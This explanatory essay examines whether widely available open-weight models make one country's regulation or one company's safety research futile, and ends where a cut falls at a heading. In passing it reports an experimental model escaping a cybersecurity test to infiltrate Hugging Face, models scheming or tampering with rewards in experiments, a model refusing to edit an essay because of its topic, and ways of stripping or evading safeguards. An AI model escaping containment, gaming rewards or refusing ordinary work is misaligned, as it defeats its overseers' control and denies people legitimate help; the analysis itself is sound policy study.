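# The argument that widely available open models defeat AI regulation and company safety research

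## Open models, closed models and the two kinds of safety effort

Much of the work to keep advanced AI from doing serious harm is done either by governments, which regulate the developers within their reach, or by companies, which study the dangers of their own models and take precautions with them. Some critics argue that neither approach can succeed, because many developers compete and some of them publish capable models that anyone can download, alter and run. A law in one country does not bind developers in another, and a company's precautions do not affect its rivals' models. Some of these critics conclude only that such efforts are not enough on their own, while others conclude that they make no useful difference. Both conclusions depend on what a developer gives up when it publishes a model.

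### Weights

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind today's chatbots and coding assistants, is essentially a very large collection of numbers called weights. Krywko (2026), in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, compares them to dials. During training, the model processes vast amounts of text while an algorithm adjusts billions or trillions of these dials until the model predicts text well. Most of the model's knowledge is stored in the weights, and engineers write none of it in by hand. Anyone with a copy of the weights and suitable computers and software can run the model.

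The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers. Customers use the model through an app or a programming interface (an API) and receive only its answers. Some developers also let customers fine-tune a closed model, which means training it a little further on their own examples, but this too happens through the developer's service. An open-weight model, or open model, is one whose weights anyone can download.

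People who download a model's weights can do many things that customers of a closed model cannot. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, mentions adapting a model to a minority language or to medical note-taking, and running it on one's own machines so that sensitive data stays there. The same freedom lets users train the model to stop refusing dangerous requests.

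An incident from the summer of 2026 shows why a respectable user might want that freedom. An experimental OpenAI model broke out of a cybersecurity test and infiltrated Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Hall writes in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* that the Hugging Face investigators first tried commercial American models, but those models' safety restrictions blocked analysis of some of the malicious code. The investigators used a Chinese open model instead.

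"Open-weight" and "open-source" have different meanings, though people often use them as synonyms. Open-source software comes with its source code and a licence that places few restrictions on users. For AI, the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition, also requires a description of the training data detailed enough for others to recreate it. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none met the training-data requirement. A few models are fully open, including one for which a Swiss public consortium published the weights, data and training code.

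Licences can be restrictive too. Willison (2026) points out that the licence of Kimi K3, a leading Chinese open model, requires a company that sells access to models as a service to have a separate agreement with the developer once its revenue passes 20 million dollars in twelve months. The argument about safety, though, depends on whether the weights are available, because a person who wants to misuse a model does not need its training data and is unlikely to be put off by the licence.

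### The computing needed to build a model and to run it

Developers use computing power, or compute, both to train a model and to run it. Training compute produces the weights, and inference compute runs the finished model each time someone uses it. Bengio and colleagues estimate that the first and largest stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. When a developer publishes the weights, others get the result of that training for free, but someone still has to pay for inference, and that expense is considerable for the largest models.

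Kimi K3, for example, has 2.8 trillion weights, stored mostly at four bits each, according to the model card from its developer, the Beijing company Moonshot AI. The weights take up at least 1.4 terabytes, all of which must be held in fast memory while the model runs. One of Nvidia's B300 data-centre chips holds 288 gigabytes, so in practice K3 needs a server with eight of them. Moonshot divided most of the model into 896 blocks, or "experts", and the software uses only 16 of these for each fragment of text, plus two that are always in use, so about 104 billion weights are active at a time. This reduces the arithmetic, which makes the model faster and cheaper to run, but it saves little memory because the next fragment may need different experts.

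*Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) argues that releasing a model is not the same as making it accessible. It estimates that the chips needed to run Llama 3.1 405B, then among the best open models, would cost at least $200,000 at early-2025 prices, not counting the rest of the server. K3 has about seven times as many weights. In Mozilla's survey of 1,411 developers, the most commonly named obstacle was the cost of infrastructure and computing.

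Anyone can download an open model, but not everyone has the hardware to run it. Users can rent hardware from cloud companies by the hour, or pay per use to firms that host open models. When Moonshot published K3's weights in July 2026, Willison found seven providers already offering it through the marketplace OpenRouter, mostly at Moonshot's own price. Smaller open models need much less hardware but are less capable. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many tests, Mozilla found the best open model three points behind the leading closed model, and the best model that fits on a single chip 23 points behind it. Hardware costs keep the strongest open models off personal computers, but they are much less of an obstacle to a company, a government or a well-funded criminal group.

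### What a developer can no longer do after publication

A company that runs its model as a service can intervene at many points between a user and a harmful result. The table lists the main ones, largely following Bengio and colleagues.

| Control | While the model is closed | Once the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | The developer can watch how people use the model and look for signs of misuse | Ends for every copy that others run |
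| Filters | Separate software screens requests and answers | Whoever runs the copy decides whether to have any |
| Bans | The developer can close an abuser's account | A private copy needs no account |
| Updates | A fix reaches all users at once | The developer can publish a fix, but nobody has to install it |
| Withdrawal | The developer can switch the model off | Hosting sites can delete their copies; copies on private machines remain |
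| Trained refusals | Part of the model itself | Travel with the weights, but users can remove them |

A developer that publishes its weights usually still sells the model as a service, and it keeps all these controls over that service. Other companies that host the model can apply similar controls to their own customers if they choose. These controls don't cover copies that people run privately, and Solaiman and colleagues note that malicious users can run such copies without any monitoring.

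The controls on closed models are also imperfect, though there is very little control over open ones. Bengio and colleagues report that attackers keep finding new ways around the safeguards of the most advanced models, for instance by splitting a harmful task into harmless-looking pieces. Closed weights can also be stolen, although they knew of no confirmed public case up to December 2025.

The publisher of an open model can only take safety measures before release. When Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro, the successor to K3, in October 2026, it said it had cut hacking data before releasing the weights (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). Moonshot could not correct a mistake in that decision after release, whereas a closed developer could fix one the following week.

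### Who publishes the strongest open models, and why

At the end of 2026, the strongest open models come mostly from the Chinese companies Moonshot, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared them with closed models on a common scale on 3 December. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led overall with 368 points. Moonshot's K3.1 Pro led the open models with 337, a level closed models had reached about three months earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323.

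Chinese models do less well on Arena, a site that ranks models by the votes of people who compare answers without knowing which model wrote them. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026) reported that none was in the site's overall top twenty in mid-November. Moonshot's older K3 came 22nd, ahead of K3.1 Pro at 29th, with Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max and Z.ai's GLM 5.3 close by. This ranking is weak evidence about risk, because voters' preferences don't measure dangerous abilities or ability in general.

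The Chinese lead is clearer in usage. Mozilla counted eight open models among the ten that handled the most text on OpenRouter in August 2026, and seven of the eight were Chinese. OpenRouter carries only part of the world's traffic, and most customers of the big American companies never use it. Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026) cites Hugging Face figures in which Chinese models accounted for 41 per cent of downloads over the preceding year. American companies release open models too. Meta did much to popularise them with Llama in 2023, and OpenAI and Google publish open families while keeping their most capable systems closed.

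A shortage of chips partly explains why a company would spend a fortune on training a model and then give it away. Three days after Moonshot launched K3 as a service, it stopped taking new subscribers because demand had overwhelmed its computers. American export controls have limited Chinese companies' access to advanced chips since 2022. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, whom Krywko interviewed, argues that open weights are a way round the shortage, since other firms then run the model on hardware they have already paid for. The model reaches more users than its maker could serve, and the maker still earns money from its own service. Moonshot also gives itself a head start by selling access before it releases the weights. Its Kimi website announced K3.1 Pro as a paid product on 23 October and promised the weights by 4 November. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*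 (2026) noted that when they came out, Huawei had already announced support for running the model on its own chips, which lessens the dependence on Nvidia.

There is also a political motive. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, presents open models as a remedy for an "intelligence gap" between rich and poor countries and contrasts them with a Western oligopoly. Even a reader who discounts the rhetoric can conclude that these companies have commercial reasons to keep publishing open models and that their government approves.

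### The two efforts under attack

The argument is aimed first at regulation by one jurisdiction, meaning rules or orders that bind the developers and sellers within one government's reach. Bengio and colleagues found in February 2026 that most AI risk management was still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions were beginning to write some of it into law. Governments can also act on a single model. The Straits Times' *Chinese start-up Moonshot unveils ‘world's largest’ open AI model Kimi K3* (2026) reports that the US government abruptly withdrew Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models in June 2026. The withdrawal was temporary, and Mozilla's August price comparison lists Fable 5 again. But about a month after the withdrawal, Moonshot unveiled K3, which by its own account came close to Fable, and it released the weights ten days later. The US government could order an American company's model off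 the market, but such an order could not withdraw weights already copied around the world. That July, a separate dispute began over whether Washington should restrict open models themselves.

The second target is the safety work of one company. This includes research into how models behave and how to make them behave as intended, as well as precautions such as testing before release, filters and limits on who may use a model. Bengio and colleagues report, for example, that in 2025 several companies released new models with additional safeguards after testing could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help in developing biological weapons. Those safeguards protect against misuse only of the models they were added to.

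Both efforts are unilateral, in the sense that one country or one company takes them on without others being bound to do the same.

### Misuse and loss of control

The harms in question are of two kinds, and the argument does not bear on them equally. Misuse is harm that a person does deliberately with a model's help, such as a fraud, a cyberattack or an attempt to make a weapon. Loss of control is harm from an AI system that acts against the intentions of the people responsible for it. (Bengio and colleagues keep the term for severe cases, in which regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. The break-in at Hugging Face was a far milder case of the same kind of failure.)

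With misuse, the attacker chooses the model. If a closed service refuses to help and an open model is good enough for the purpose, the refusal may only inconvenience the attacker and perhaps give them somewhat worse results. Open weights weaken the case for unilateral safety effort most when the concern is misuse.

Loss of control is different because hardly anyone wants it. A company that discovers how to make models reliably follow their developers' intentions can publish the method, and its competitors have their own reason to adopt it, at least if it is cheap. Safety research can spread much as weights do. Keeping weights private does not remove the danger either. The model that broke into Hugging Face was an unreleased one inside a leading American company.

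Open weights still matter for loss of control, which Bengio and colleagues say requires three conditions. The system must be capable enough to undermine human oversight, it must have a tendency to do so, and someone must deploy it where it has the opportunity, for example with access to cloud computers and permission to run code. A careful developer can work on all three while it runs the model itself. After the weights are published, each user decides what the system may access and can retrain it to change its tendencies. Some users might deliberately set a system against human control, and any resulting loss of control would also be a case of misuse.

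## The argument stated premise by premise, and who makes it

The argument against unilateral safety efforts has no single author. Parts of it appear in a leaked company memo, in opinion essays, in forum posts and in a statement by the head of an AI company, and the people who wrote them wanted different things. None of them sets it out as a chain of premises. Pieced together from their texts, it runs like this:

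1. Many developers compete to build capable models, and some of them publish the weights.
2. Nobody can recall published weights, and users can remove the safeguards trained into them.
3. One country's rules and one company's research do not bind developers elsewhere or people who run a model privately.
4. One capable model in the wrong hands is enough for serious harm.

Therefore unilateral safety efforts cannot by themselves prevent the harm.

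The premise about competition holds as long as one developer near the frontier publishes its weights, even if most others keep theirs private. If Moonshot stopped publishing tomorrow, Z.ai, DeepSeek or Alibaba could continue. According to the premise about recall, each release is permanent, even if its dangers are discovered only a year later.

The premise about reach is least true of safety research, whose results can travel, although nobody has to use them.

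The argument depends most on the premise that one capable model is enough, which is truer of some harms than others. A rule that halves the number of people who can run a convincing scam will probably reduce the number of victims, but one successful attempt is enough to start a deliberate pandemic. Suppose that *n* groups run a dangerous model without precautions and that each has the same small, independent chance *p* of causing a catastrophe in a given year. The chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is one in 100,000 and there are 100,000 such groups, that comes to about 63 per cent. These invented figures show how an event that is very unlikely in any one case becomes likely across many, and why a rule that stops most people can still fail.

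The same premise, that a model in the wrong hands is "enough", also assumes that the attacker will get past all other defences, such as patched software, a laboratory supplier that checks its customers, and the police.

### What the futility claim adds

The conclusion above is the insufficiency claim, and it is modest. Few safety measures of any kind prevent a harm entirely on their own. The futility claim, that unilateral efforts make no useful difference, does not follow from the four premises. It needs a fifth:

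5. Open models replace whatever a unilateral effort withholds, so fully and so soon that the effort changes neither the likelihood nor the scale of the harm.

In the invented example, a measure that cut the number of groups from 100,000 to 10,000 would lower the yearly chance of catastrophe from 63 per cent to about 10 per cent. The measure would not be pointless, even though a catastrophe could still happen. Anyone who called it pointless would have to show that the other 90,000 groups had switched to an open model that served them just as well.

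That could be false if the open model is less capable, arrives later, or needs hardware and skills that some of those groups lack. Suppose a company's closed model refuses to help a novice grow a dangerous virus, and an open model with the same knowledge comes out six months later. The refusal was insufficient, but it was futile only if the six-month delay and the difficulty of getting the open model to work made no difference to anyone.

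For safety research, the fifth premise must also include the claim that nothing the company learns is useful to anyone else, including the developers of open models and the people defending against those models.

### Schneier's case that control is futile

The computer-security specialist Bruce Schneier (2026) states the futility claim most plainly in *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle*, which *Foreign Policy* published in July, soon after the break-in at Hugging Face. In April Anthropic had announced that its Mythos model was too good at finding software vulnerabilities for general release. The large American companies had since tried to keep such abilities from ordinary users, which Schneier thinks they can't do.

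Part of the reason is technical. An AI agent consists of a model and a "harness", the software that sits between the model and the user, controls what each sees and coordinates several models when a task needs them. Schneier argues that a smaller open model with a more sophisticated harness can equal a frontier model. His example is the Czech company Aisle, which used a smaller, cheaper model to reproduce Mythos's results in finding vulnerabilities. He also cites Kimi K3, which he thinks rivals its American competitors and which anyone can use for an attack. He estimates that any technical advantage the American companies still have is a few months.

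From this he concludes that these measures are "all futile": limiting models to selected users, export controls on models and chips, blocking certain kinds of questions, mandatory kill switches, and pauses in research. He writes that most of them apply only nationally, most do not affect models that people run on their own machines, and none accounts for the pace of development in the rest of the world.

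Those reasons support the insufficiency claim well. Schneier goes beyond that claim by treating a lead of a few months as no lead at all, and he gives no argument for this. Export controls on chips also fit his list badly. They limit who can train a model, before there are any weights to download, so it doesn't matter that they don't affect a finished model running on somebody's own computer.

Schneier's strongest points support a different complaint, that restrictions do harm. Attackers and defenders use the same skill to find vulnerabilities, and the investigators at Hugging Face had to use a Chinese model because American ones would not help. Schneier adds that Claude Fable 5 refused to edit his essay because of its topic. He also expects newer models to attack software that older models wrote, in which case defenders will always need the most capable model. If he is right, blocking these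 capabilities harms defenders, so it isn't futile in the sense of changing nothing. The evidence for this harm also comes entirely from cybersecurity.

Schneier's essay claims less than readers might assume. He writes that regulation would have to be global, which "feels like an impossible prospect in today's world", but he does not call all regulation useless. He also does not list research into how models behave among the futile measures, although he thinks models will always be liable to do what people ask in ways those people didn't want, because human language never specifies a goal completely. His prediction that AI companies' money will neuter American regulation is about lobbying, and it would hold even if open models did not exist.

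### The argument applied to safety research

*We Have No Plan for Preventing Loss of Control in Open Models* (2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, applies the argument to AI companies' safety research. It focuses on "control" research, which develops techniques that let a developer stay in charge of a powerful system, such as safeguards and tests that warn of deception. The author observes that nearly all of this research assumes that whoever operates the system wants to stay in charge and will take at least basic precautions. A person who downloads an open model may not care about either. In April 2023 an anonymous developer was already willing to set up a primitive agent called ChaosGPT and tell it to destroy humanity, though it did no serious damage.

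The author asked several researchers about the problem in August 2024 and found them less worried. Their most common answer was that closed models would stay ahead, so any loss of control would show up first inside a company, and the world would then have time to stop the release of open models that posed the same risk.

The author doubts nearly every step in that answer. A company might not report what it found. In its policy, which the author rates as probably the strongest on disclosure, Anthropic promised only summaries about models already in use and nothing about models in development. Researchers had not agreed on what would count as a serious warning, and were already arguing over whether to worry at all about experiments in which models schemed or tampered with their own rewards. If one company did give a warning, others might go on publishing out of conviction, and no government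 had committed to stopping them.

The author states a strong form of the premise about one capable model. As long as the public has even one powerful open model, the world faces "roughly the same global loss-of-control risks" as if every model of that class were open. This is plausible if a second or third open model brings in few new users, because anyone who wanted such a model already had the first. It is less plausible if the first model needs a server with eight data-centre chips and the next fits on one chip.

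A commenter on the post raised a problem with relying on testing before release to settle the matter, which is that tests can only measure what people know how to get out of a model at the time. When Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, nobody could turn it into a model that reasons at length before answering. By February 2025, people could do so very cheaply by fine-tuning it on a thousand worked examples.

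However, *We Have No Plan* makes only the insufficiency claim. It calls existing control research "extremely important" and asks for more work on the case where the operator takes no precautions. Another commenter, who researches control techniques, replied that the world is still better off if some developers, preferably the more powerful ones, have their models under control, because those models can help defend against uncontrolled ones and compete with them. That reply is compatible with the post's claim, but it counts against using the post to show that company research is pointless.

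In February 2026 the same author published a sequel in reply to Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. A month earlier Amodei had published *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay of nearly 20,000 words that sets out the dangers of powerful AI and a plan for meeting them but never mentions open models. The sequel covers the protections that Anthropic gives its own model, Claude, including training on a document of values, a filter that blocks answers about biological weapons, and the power to refuse customers. Its author argues that each protection depends on the company holding the weights, and concludes that open models will quite likely undermine most or all of the defences Amodei proposes.

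"All" goes too far, because Amodei's plan also includes compulsory screening of synthetic DNA orders, early detection of outbreaks, better air purification and faster vaccines. These measures work equally well whichever model an attacker has used. The criticism is fair for the plan's safeguards on models, which Amodei expects to be the main defence against biological weapons for now.

Amodei comes close to the argument without relying on published weights. He writes that the worst companies can endanger everyone even if the best have excellent practices, and that the only solution is legislation. He also thinks it "fundamentally untenable" to stop or even substantially slow the technology, because if one company does not build powerful AI, others will do so nearly as fast, and if every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would keep going. Competition alone is therefore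 enough to support the insufficiency claim. Published weights make the problem harder to solve through legislation, because a law that bound every AI company in the world would address Amodei's worry about the worst of them but would not reach copies that people had already downloaded.

### Two forerunners from 2023

People sometimes trace the argument to a memo that circulated inside Google in April 2023. The analysts Patel and Ahmad (2023) published the leaked text that May in *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*, and stressed that it was one employee's opinion, which they did not share. Fortune (2023) named the employee as Luke Sernau, a senior engineer. Sernau argued that neither Google nor OpenAI had a moat, meaning a lasting advantage that protects a business from competitors. Meta's first Llama model had leaked a few weeks before the memo, and hobbyists and university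 groups were already adapting it for a few hundred dollars using LoRA, a method that trains a small add-on and leaves the model's original weights unchanged.

Most of the memo is about customers, who Sernau thinks would not pay for a restricted model when a free, unrestricted one was about as good. But he also lists "responsible release" as a problem that open models have made irrelevant rather than solved. He calls Google and OpenAI's tight control over the use of their models "a fiction", because anyone with an unsanctioned purpose could choose a freely available model instead.

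That is an early form of the premise that open models replace whatever a company withholds. But Sernau does not mention regulation or safety research, and nothing in the memo suggests that he had catastrophic harm in mind. He was describing small models, whose developers were pleased when users could not tell their answers from ChatGPT's. He recommended, for commercial reasons, that Google publish some small models of its own and lead the open community. He also predicted that open models would eventually eclipse OpenAI's unless OpenAI changed its stance, but more than three years later the best closed models were still some months ahead.

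Jeremy Howard (2023), in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, comes closer. Howard, an AI researcher and teacher, was responding to a white paper that proposed safety standards for the most capable models, a regulator to enforce them, and possibly a licence requirement for developing such models. He calls this attempt to control AI "pointless and ineffective". He argues that weights are just numbers, which people can steal by hacking, bribery or blackmail and then copy for free. A large company or a government could also pay for its own training run, which he estimated would cost about 100 million dollars. He also doesn't think limits on computing power would hold, since volunteers could pool their gaming computers over the internet to train a model. He thinks only worldwide surveillance of computers and the bombing of data centres could make such rules work.

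Howard's argument is similar, but it relies on a different mechanism. In his scenario, the law forbids publication, and the models spread through theft and private training. More than ineffectiveness, he fears that the rules would keep ordinary people away from powerful models while companies, states and criminals had full use of them, and that this gap in power could end in violence or subjection. In his abstract, he is more careful and says only that such proposals will "likely be ineffective or counterproductive".

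Howard also rejects the idea that one capable model in the wrong hands is decisive. He expects most people to use open models to create and to protect, and society to cope better with threats because it has them. He supports a good deal of regulation, as long as it applies to the use of AI and not its development: rules for high-risk applications, liability for those who cause harm, and compulsory disclosure when someone connects an AI system to sensitive infrastructure. He therefore does not hold the view that national regulation is hopeless.

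### The same premises, opposite conclusions

People who accept most of these premises have made recommendations ranging from publishing more models to shutting down all frontier development. What to do also depends on other judgements, above all whether defenders can keep up with attackers and whether rival governments can reach agreements.

Some conclude that governments should leave open models alone. On 24 July 2026, while Washington was considering action against Chinese models, a group of technology companies published the letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The signatories concede that developers lose control of weights once they release them, and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they oppose a prohibition, arguing that attackers will have advanced AI anyway and defenders need models of comparable strength. According to Willison's *Open letters about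 AI development* (2026), the letter had 235 corporate signatories by 2 August. Many of them have a commercial interest in open models, but Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) noted that Google and OpenAI had also signed, although both sell mostly closed models.

Because Schneier sees no prospect of a global agreement, he wants the American government to make clear that it will not ban models with sophisticated cyber capabilities, so that defenders have the best tools available.

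Anthropic did not sign the letter, but in a statement it published on 27 July, Amodei used part of the argument. Some officials were reportedly considering banning American businesses from using Chinese open models. He wrote that such a ban would do nothing against cyberattacks or biological attacks, because the people who commit them are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. But he did not conclude that control is hopeless. He asked for tighter controls on chips, a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, and compulsory safety testing of every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. To be effective, the testing would have to be global and include China. He thinks this may be possible for biological weapons, because China has its own reasons to fear them.

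Schneier and Amodei differ partly because they are thinking of different harms. Amodei worries most about biology, where a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while a defence takes years to develop and distribute even when everything goes well. He is more hopeful about cyberattacks, and wrote in January that with proper investment, defence might keep pace. A person could agree with Schneier about software and with Amodei about biology without contradiction.

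*We Have No Plan* argues that a partial ban on open models would fail because companies would use them through subsidiaries in countries without a ban. An effective ban would therefore need at least the United States, the European Union, China and Russia to agree within the year or so that then separated open models from closed ones. Enforcement would be even harder. Decades of laws against pirated films and software have not kept people from getting them, so a ban on possessing certain weights might require extreme penalties and surveillance of private computers. The author finds the prospect of global restriction frightening, opposes regulating open models for now, and asks researchers to look for alternatives while there is time. One commenter replied that the only plan worth pursuing is for governments to halt all frontier development immediately.

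The blog Astral Codex Ten, popular with people who worry about AI risk, takes a more patient view in *Open Questions On Open Weights* (August 2026). The writer accepts that nobody can permanently secure an open model against misuse or loss of control, and he doubts that open weights will last, but he would not spend political effort on a ban now. If closed models remain about six months ahead, and if their developers learn to make them safe, those models can provide warning of what is coming and help people prepare for it. He expects the early disasters from misuse to be small, such as a costly hack or a clumsy anthrax attack, and expects governments to clamp down as soon as they occur. He admits that this reasoning has one serious weakness, which is that biological attacks are so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that there might be no small attack before a very large one.

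Astral Codex Ten also reports that most AI safety organisations have stayed neutral on open weights, and its writer knows of none that has made opposing them central to its campaigning. People sometimes use the futility claim against a movement to ban open models, but few people openly belong to one.

### Two arguments that people mix in with this one

Many of these texts also contain the objection that regulation entrenches large companies. Howard argues at length that a licence adds to the cost of entering the market, that established firms can influence the body that grants it, and that the strongest models end up with a few companies. This objection applies only if the rules work at least well enough to keep new competitors out, whereas the argument from open models is that the rules fail. The two are in tension, because a law that cannot stop people from getting capable models also cannot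 give a few companies exclusive possession of them. Anyone who uses both needs a distinction like Howard's. He says the rules he opposes would bind people who obey the law but be useless against those who don't.

The other argument is that openness itself makes AI safer. The letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* says that outside researchers can examine an open model, find its weaknesses and develop safeguards for it, much as many programmers check open-source software. It adds that reliance on a few closed models creates single points of failure. This conflicts with the argument at the start of this section, that published models defeat safety efforts. Amodei agrees with much of the letter, but thinks it at least as likely that open weights make safeguards harder to develop and that broad access favours attackers. He wants tests before release to decide the question.

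A hypothetical case helps show which argument someone is making. If every developer in the world, including those in China, agreed to stop publishing weights and kept the agreement, the argument from open models would lose most of its force, though theft and the copies already in circulation would still support it. The objection about entrenchment would grow stronger, because the companies that already had the best models would face less competition. People who believe openness makes AI safer would say the agreement had made the world more dangerous.

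## Why competition can cancel one developer's restraint

Competition can undo one developer's restraint even if nobody publishes model weights. If a company puts strict filters on its model, or holds back a model it considers dangerous, some of its users may move to a less careful supplier. The company may also cut its precautions to keep up with its rivals. Its discoveries may reach those rivals, who can then offer the same capability without the precautions.

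### How the benefit leaks away

People who want help with a crime leave a developer because of its model's refusals. Ordinary customers leave for a cheaper or more capable model, or because safeguards get in the way of legitimate work, as they did for the investigators at Hugging Face. These customers do no harm by leaving, but their money goes to a rival. There is little evidence on how often safety measures drive customers away. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) describes Anthropic and OpenAI as careful not to slow down so much that customers defect to a more capable competitor, but gives no figures.

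A company that fears falling behind may cut its precautions before it loses any customers. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes an experiment in which pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development without knowing when the race would end. Unsafe development brought faster progress and higher immediate payoffs, but increased a risk to the player, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group. The researchers concluded that early habits, the opponent's behaviour and fear of falling behind all led to unsafe choices, and that players' risk preferences alone could not explain those choices. A real company might be more tempted than the players were, because they bore the risk themselves, while much of the harm from an AI catastrophe would fall on people outside the company.

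Capability spreads when a company publishes its methods. It also spreads through distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on the answers of the company's model, at a fraction of the original cost. The new model gains some of the original's abilities but not its filters and account checks, which run on the first company's servers.

Although distillation weakens the case for filters, it strengthens the case for delay, because rivals cannot distil a model that nobody outside the company can query. A pause by the leader will therefore slow rivals that depend heavily on its methods and answers, so critics who say that followers copy everything from the leader cannot also say that its pause would make no difference to them. Rivals that are nearly level and do their own research will overtake a leader that pauses. In June 2026 Anthropic expected that a pause by one developer would mostly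 hand the lead to whoever kept going, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*.

### Weakest links and best shots

Economists use the theory of public goods to describe when one participant's effort counts. A public good benefits everyone in a group, whether or not they helped to provide it. Economists usually add up the individual contributions to find how much the group gets, but Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, examined two other rules. Under the weakest-link rule, the group gets only as much as its smallest contributor provides: *X* = min(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ). For example, if each landowner builds one stretch of a flood wall, the water comes in at the lowest stretch. Under the best-shot rule, the group gets as much as its largest contributor provides: *X* = max(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ). If several laboratories look for a vaccine,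 one success may be enough.

Keeping a dangerous capability away from the public is close to a weakest-link problem, because if nine models refuse to help, people can use a tenth that is just as capable and doesn't refuse. Safety research is closer to a best-shot problem, because every developer can use a method that one company has published. A company could therefore have almost no power to prevent misuse but still play a decisive part in preventing loss of control.

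Hirshleifer found that the shortfall in voluntary contributions is milder under the weakest-link rule than in the usual case, although people often use "weakest link" to suggest that cooperation is hopeless. A landowner who builds a low wall floods his own land along with everyone else's. The shortfall is worse than usual under the best-shot rule, where a laboratory can hope that another will find the vaccine. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (1989), Harrison and Hirshleifer tested these predictions by having people contribute in turn, and the results strongly confirmed them.

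This is less reassuring when the participants want different amounts of the good. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer 1985), a correction to the original paper, works through the case of two people who each match the other's contribution up to a personal limit. If one is willing to contribute at most three units of safety and the other eight, both contribute three, because the extra five would achieve nothing. The outcome depends on whoever has the lowest limit, which could be a developer who thinks the danger is exaggerated or one who expects other people to suffer the harm. Raising the level further would benefit the more willing participant but leave the other worse off, so a willing developer may do more good by persuading or paying the reluctant one than by taking extra precautions itself.

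Most harms fall between the two rules. Hirshleifer also describes these intermediate cases, in which the smallest contribution counts most but the others still matter. Fraud is probably one of them, because a criminal can find a lax model, but some would-be fraudsters will not bother to look for one or will struggle to run it.

### The unilateralist's curse

A developer can make a dangerous release without being greedy or careless. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) consider a group whose members care only about the common good and can each take a step that affects all the others. They show that if each member acts only on their own judgement, the group takes the step more often than it should.

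One developer's restraint may not prevent publication, because developers can overestimate or underestimate a model's harm. Suppose that publishing a certain model would do more harm than good. Most developers who consider the question will see this, but the one who most underestimates the harm is the most likely to publish. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) compares this to the "winner's curse" at auctions, where the highest bidder has often paid too much because nobody else valued the item so highly. An Effective Altruism Forum entry (Schubert, 2022) lists other examples, including leaks about weapons technology and the introduction of rabbits to Australia.

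Publishing weights is an unusually clear example of how competition can cancel one developer's restraint, because a single release is enough to make a model widely available and nobody can reverse it. Restraint therefore works only if every developer able to publish such a model keeps deciding not to.

Schubert mentions three remedies: members can decide as a group, discuss the question before acting, or follow a norm of deferring to one another. The post *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* objects that the curse is not a flaw in all collective action, since rational people who know they might be wrong act more cautiously. A developer could notice that nine competitors have similar models but have not published them, and treat that as evidence of danger. But the competitors may have held back only to protect their revenue, and then their restraint would be weak evidence about safety.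 The theory also assumes pure motives, whereas a developer that expects to profit from a release has another reason to judge it safe.

### Ten developers

Suppose ten developers each have a model that would be dangerous to publish, and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of publishing it, perhaps because its tests miss the danger. The chance that none publishes is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent, so the chance of at least one release is about 65 per cent. The table gives this chance under other assumptions.

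| What the developers do | Chance of at least one release |
|---|---|
| Each has an independent 10% chance of publishing | 65% |
| One abstains and the other nine stay at 10% | 61% |
| One abstains and the other nine rise to 11% | 65% |
| One abstains and the other nine fall to 5% | 37% |
| All ten fall to 5% | 40% |
| All ten always make the same decision, with a 10% chance of publishing | 10% |
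| One is determined to publish | 100% |

The developer that abstains removes its own risk completely, but the overall risk falls by only four percentage points, and a change in its rivals' behaviour can easily outweigh that. If each rival became one percentage point more likely to publish, perhaps because it was now competing for the abstainer's customers, the total would return to 65 per cent. If the abstainer's example instead persuaded its rivals to halve their own chances of publishing, the total would fall to 37 per cent.

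The calculation also assumes that developers decide independently. Developers that use the same flawed test, or face the same commercial pressure, tend to make the same mistake. If all ten always made the same decision, the chance of a release would be only 10 per cent, and one developer's abstention would not lower it, because the other nine would still publish in the same cases. Real developers probably fall between full independence and full agreement. For example, if commercial pressure raises every developer's chance of releasing to 40 per cent in one case out of five, and the chance is 2.5 per cent otherwise, each developer's average is still 10 per cent, but the chance of at least one release is 38 per cent.

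A group decision would help far more if everyone obeyed it. If the ten developers voted independently and published only when at least six judged the model safe, they would release the dangerous model in about one in 6,800 cases.

A single developer determined to publish its models defeats all these arrangements except a binding one. The critics have this case in mind, and it is realistic, because several Chinese companies publish their best models as a business strategy. By holding back, the other nine developers can then affect only how quickly that developer catches up and what is available before it does.

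### The race model

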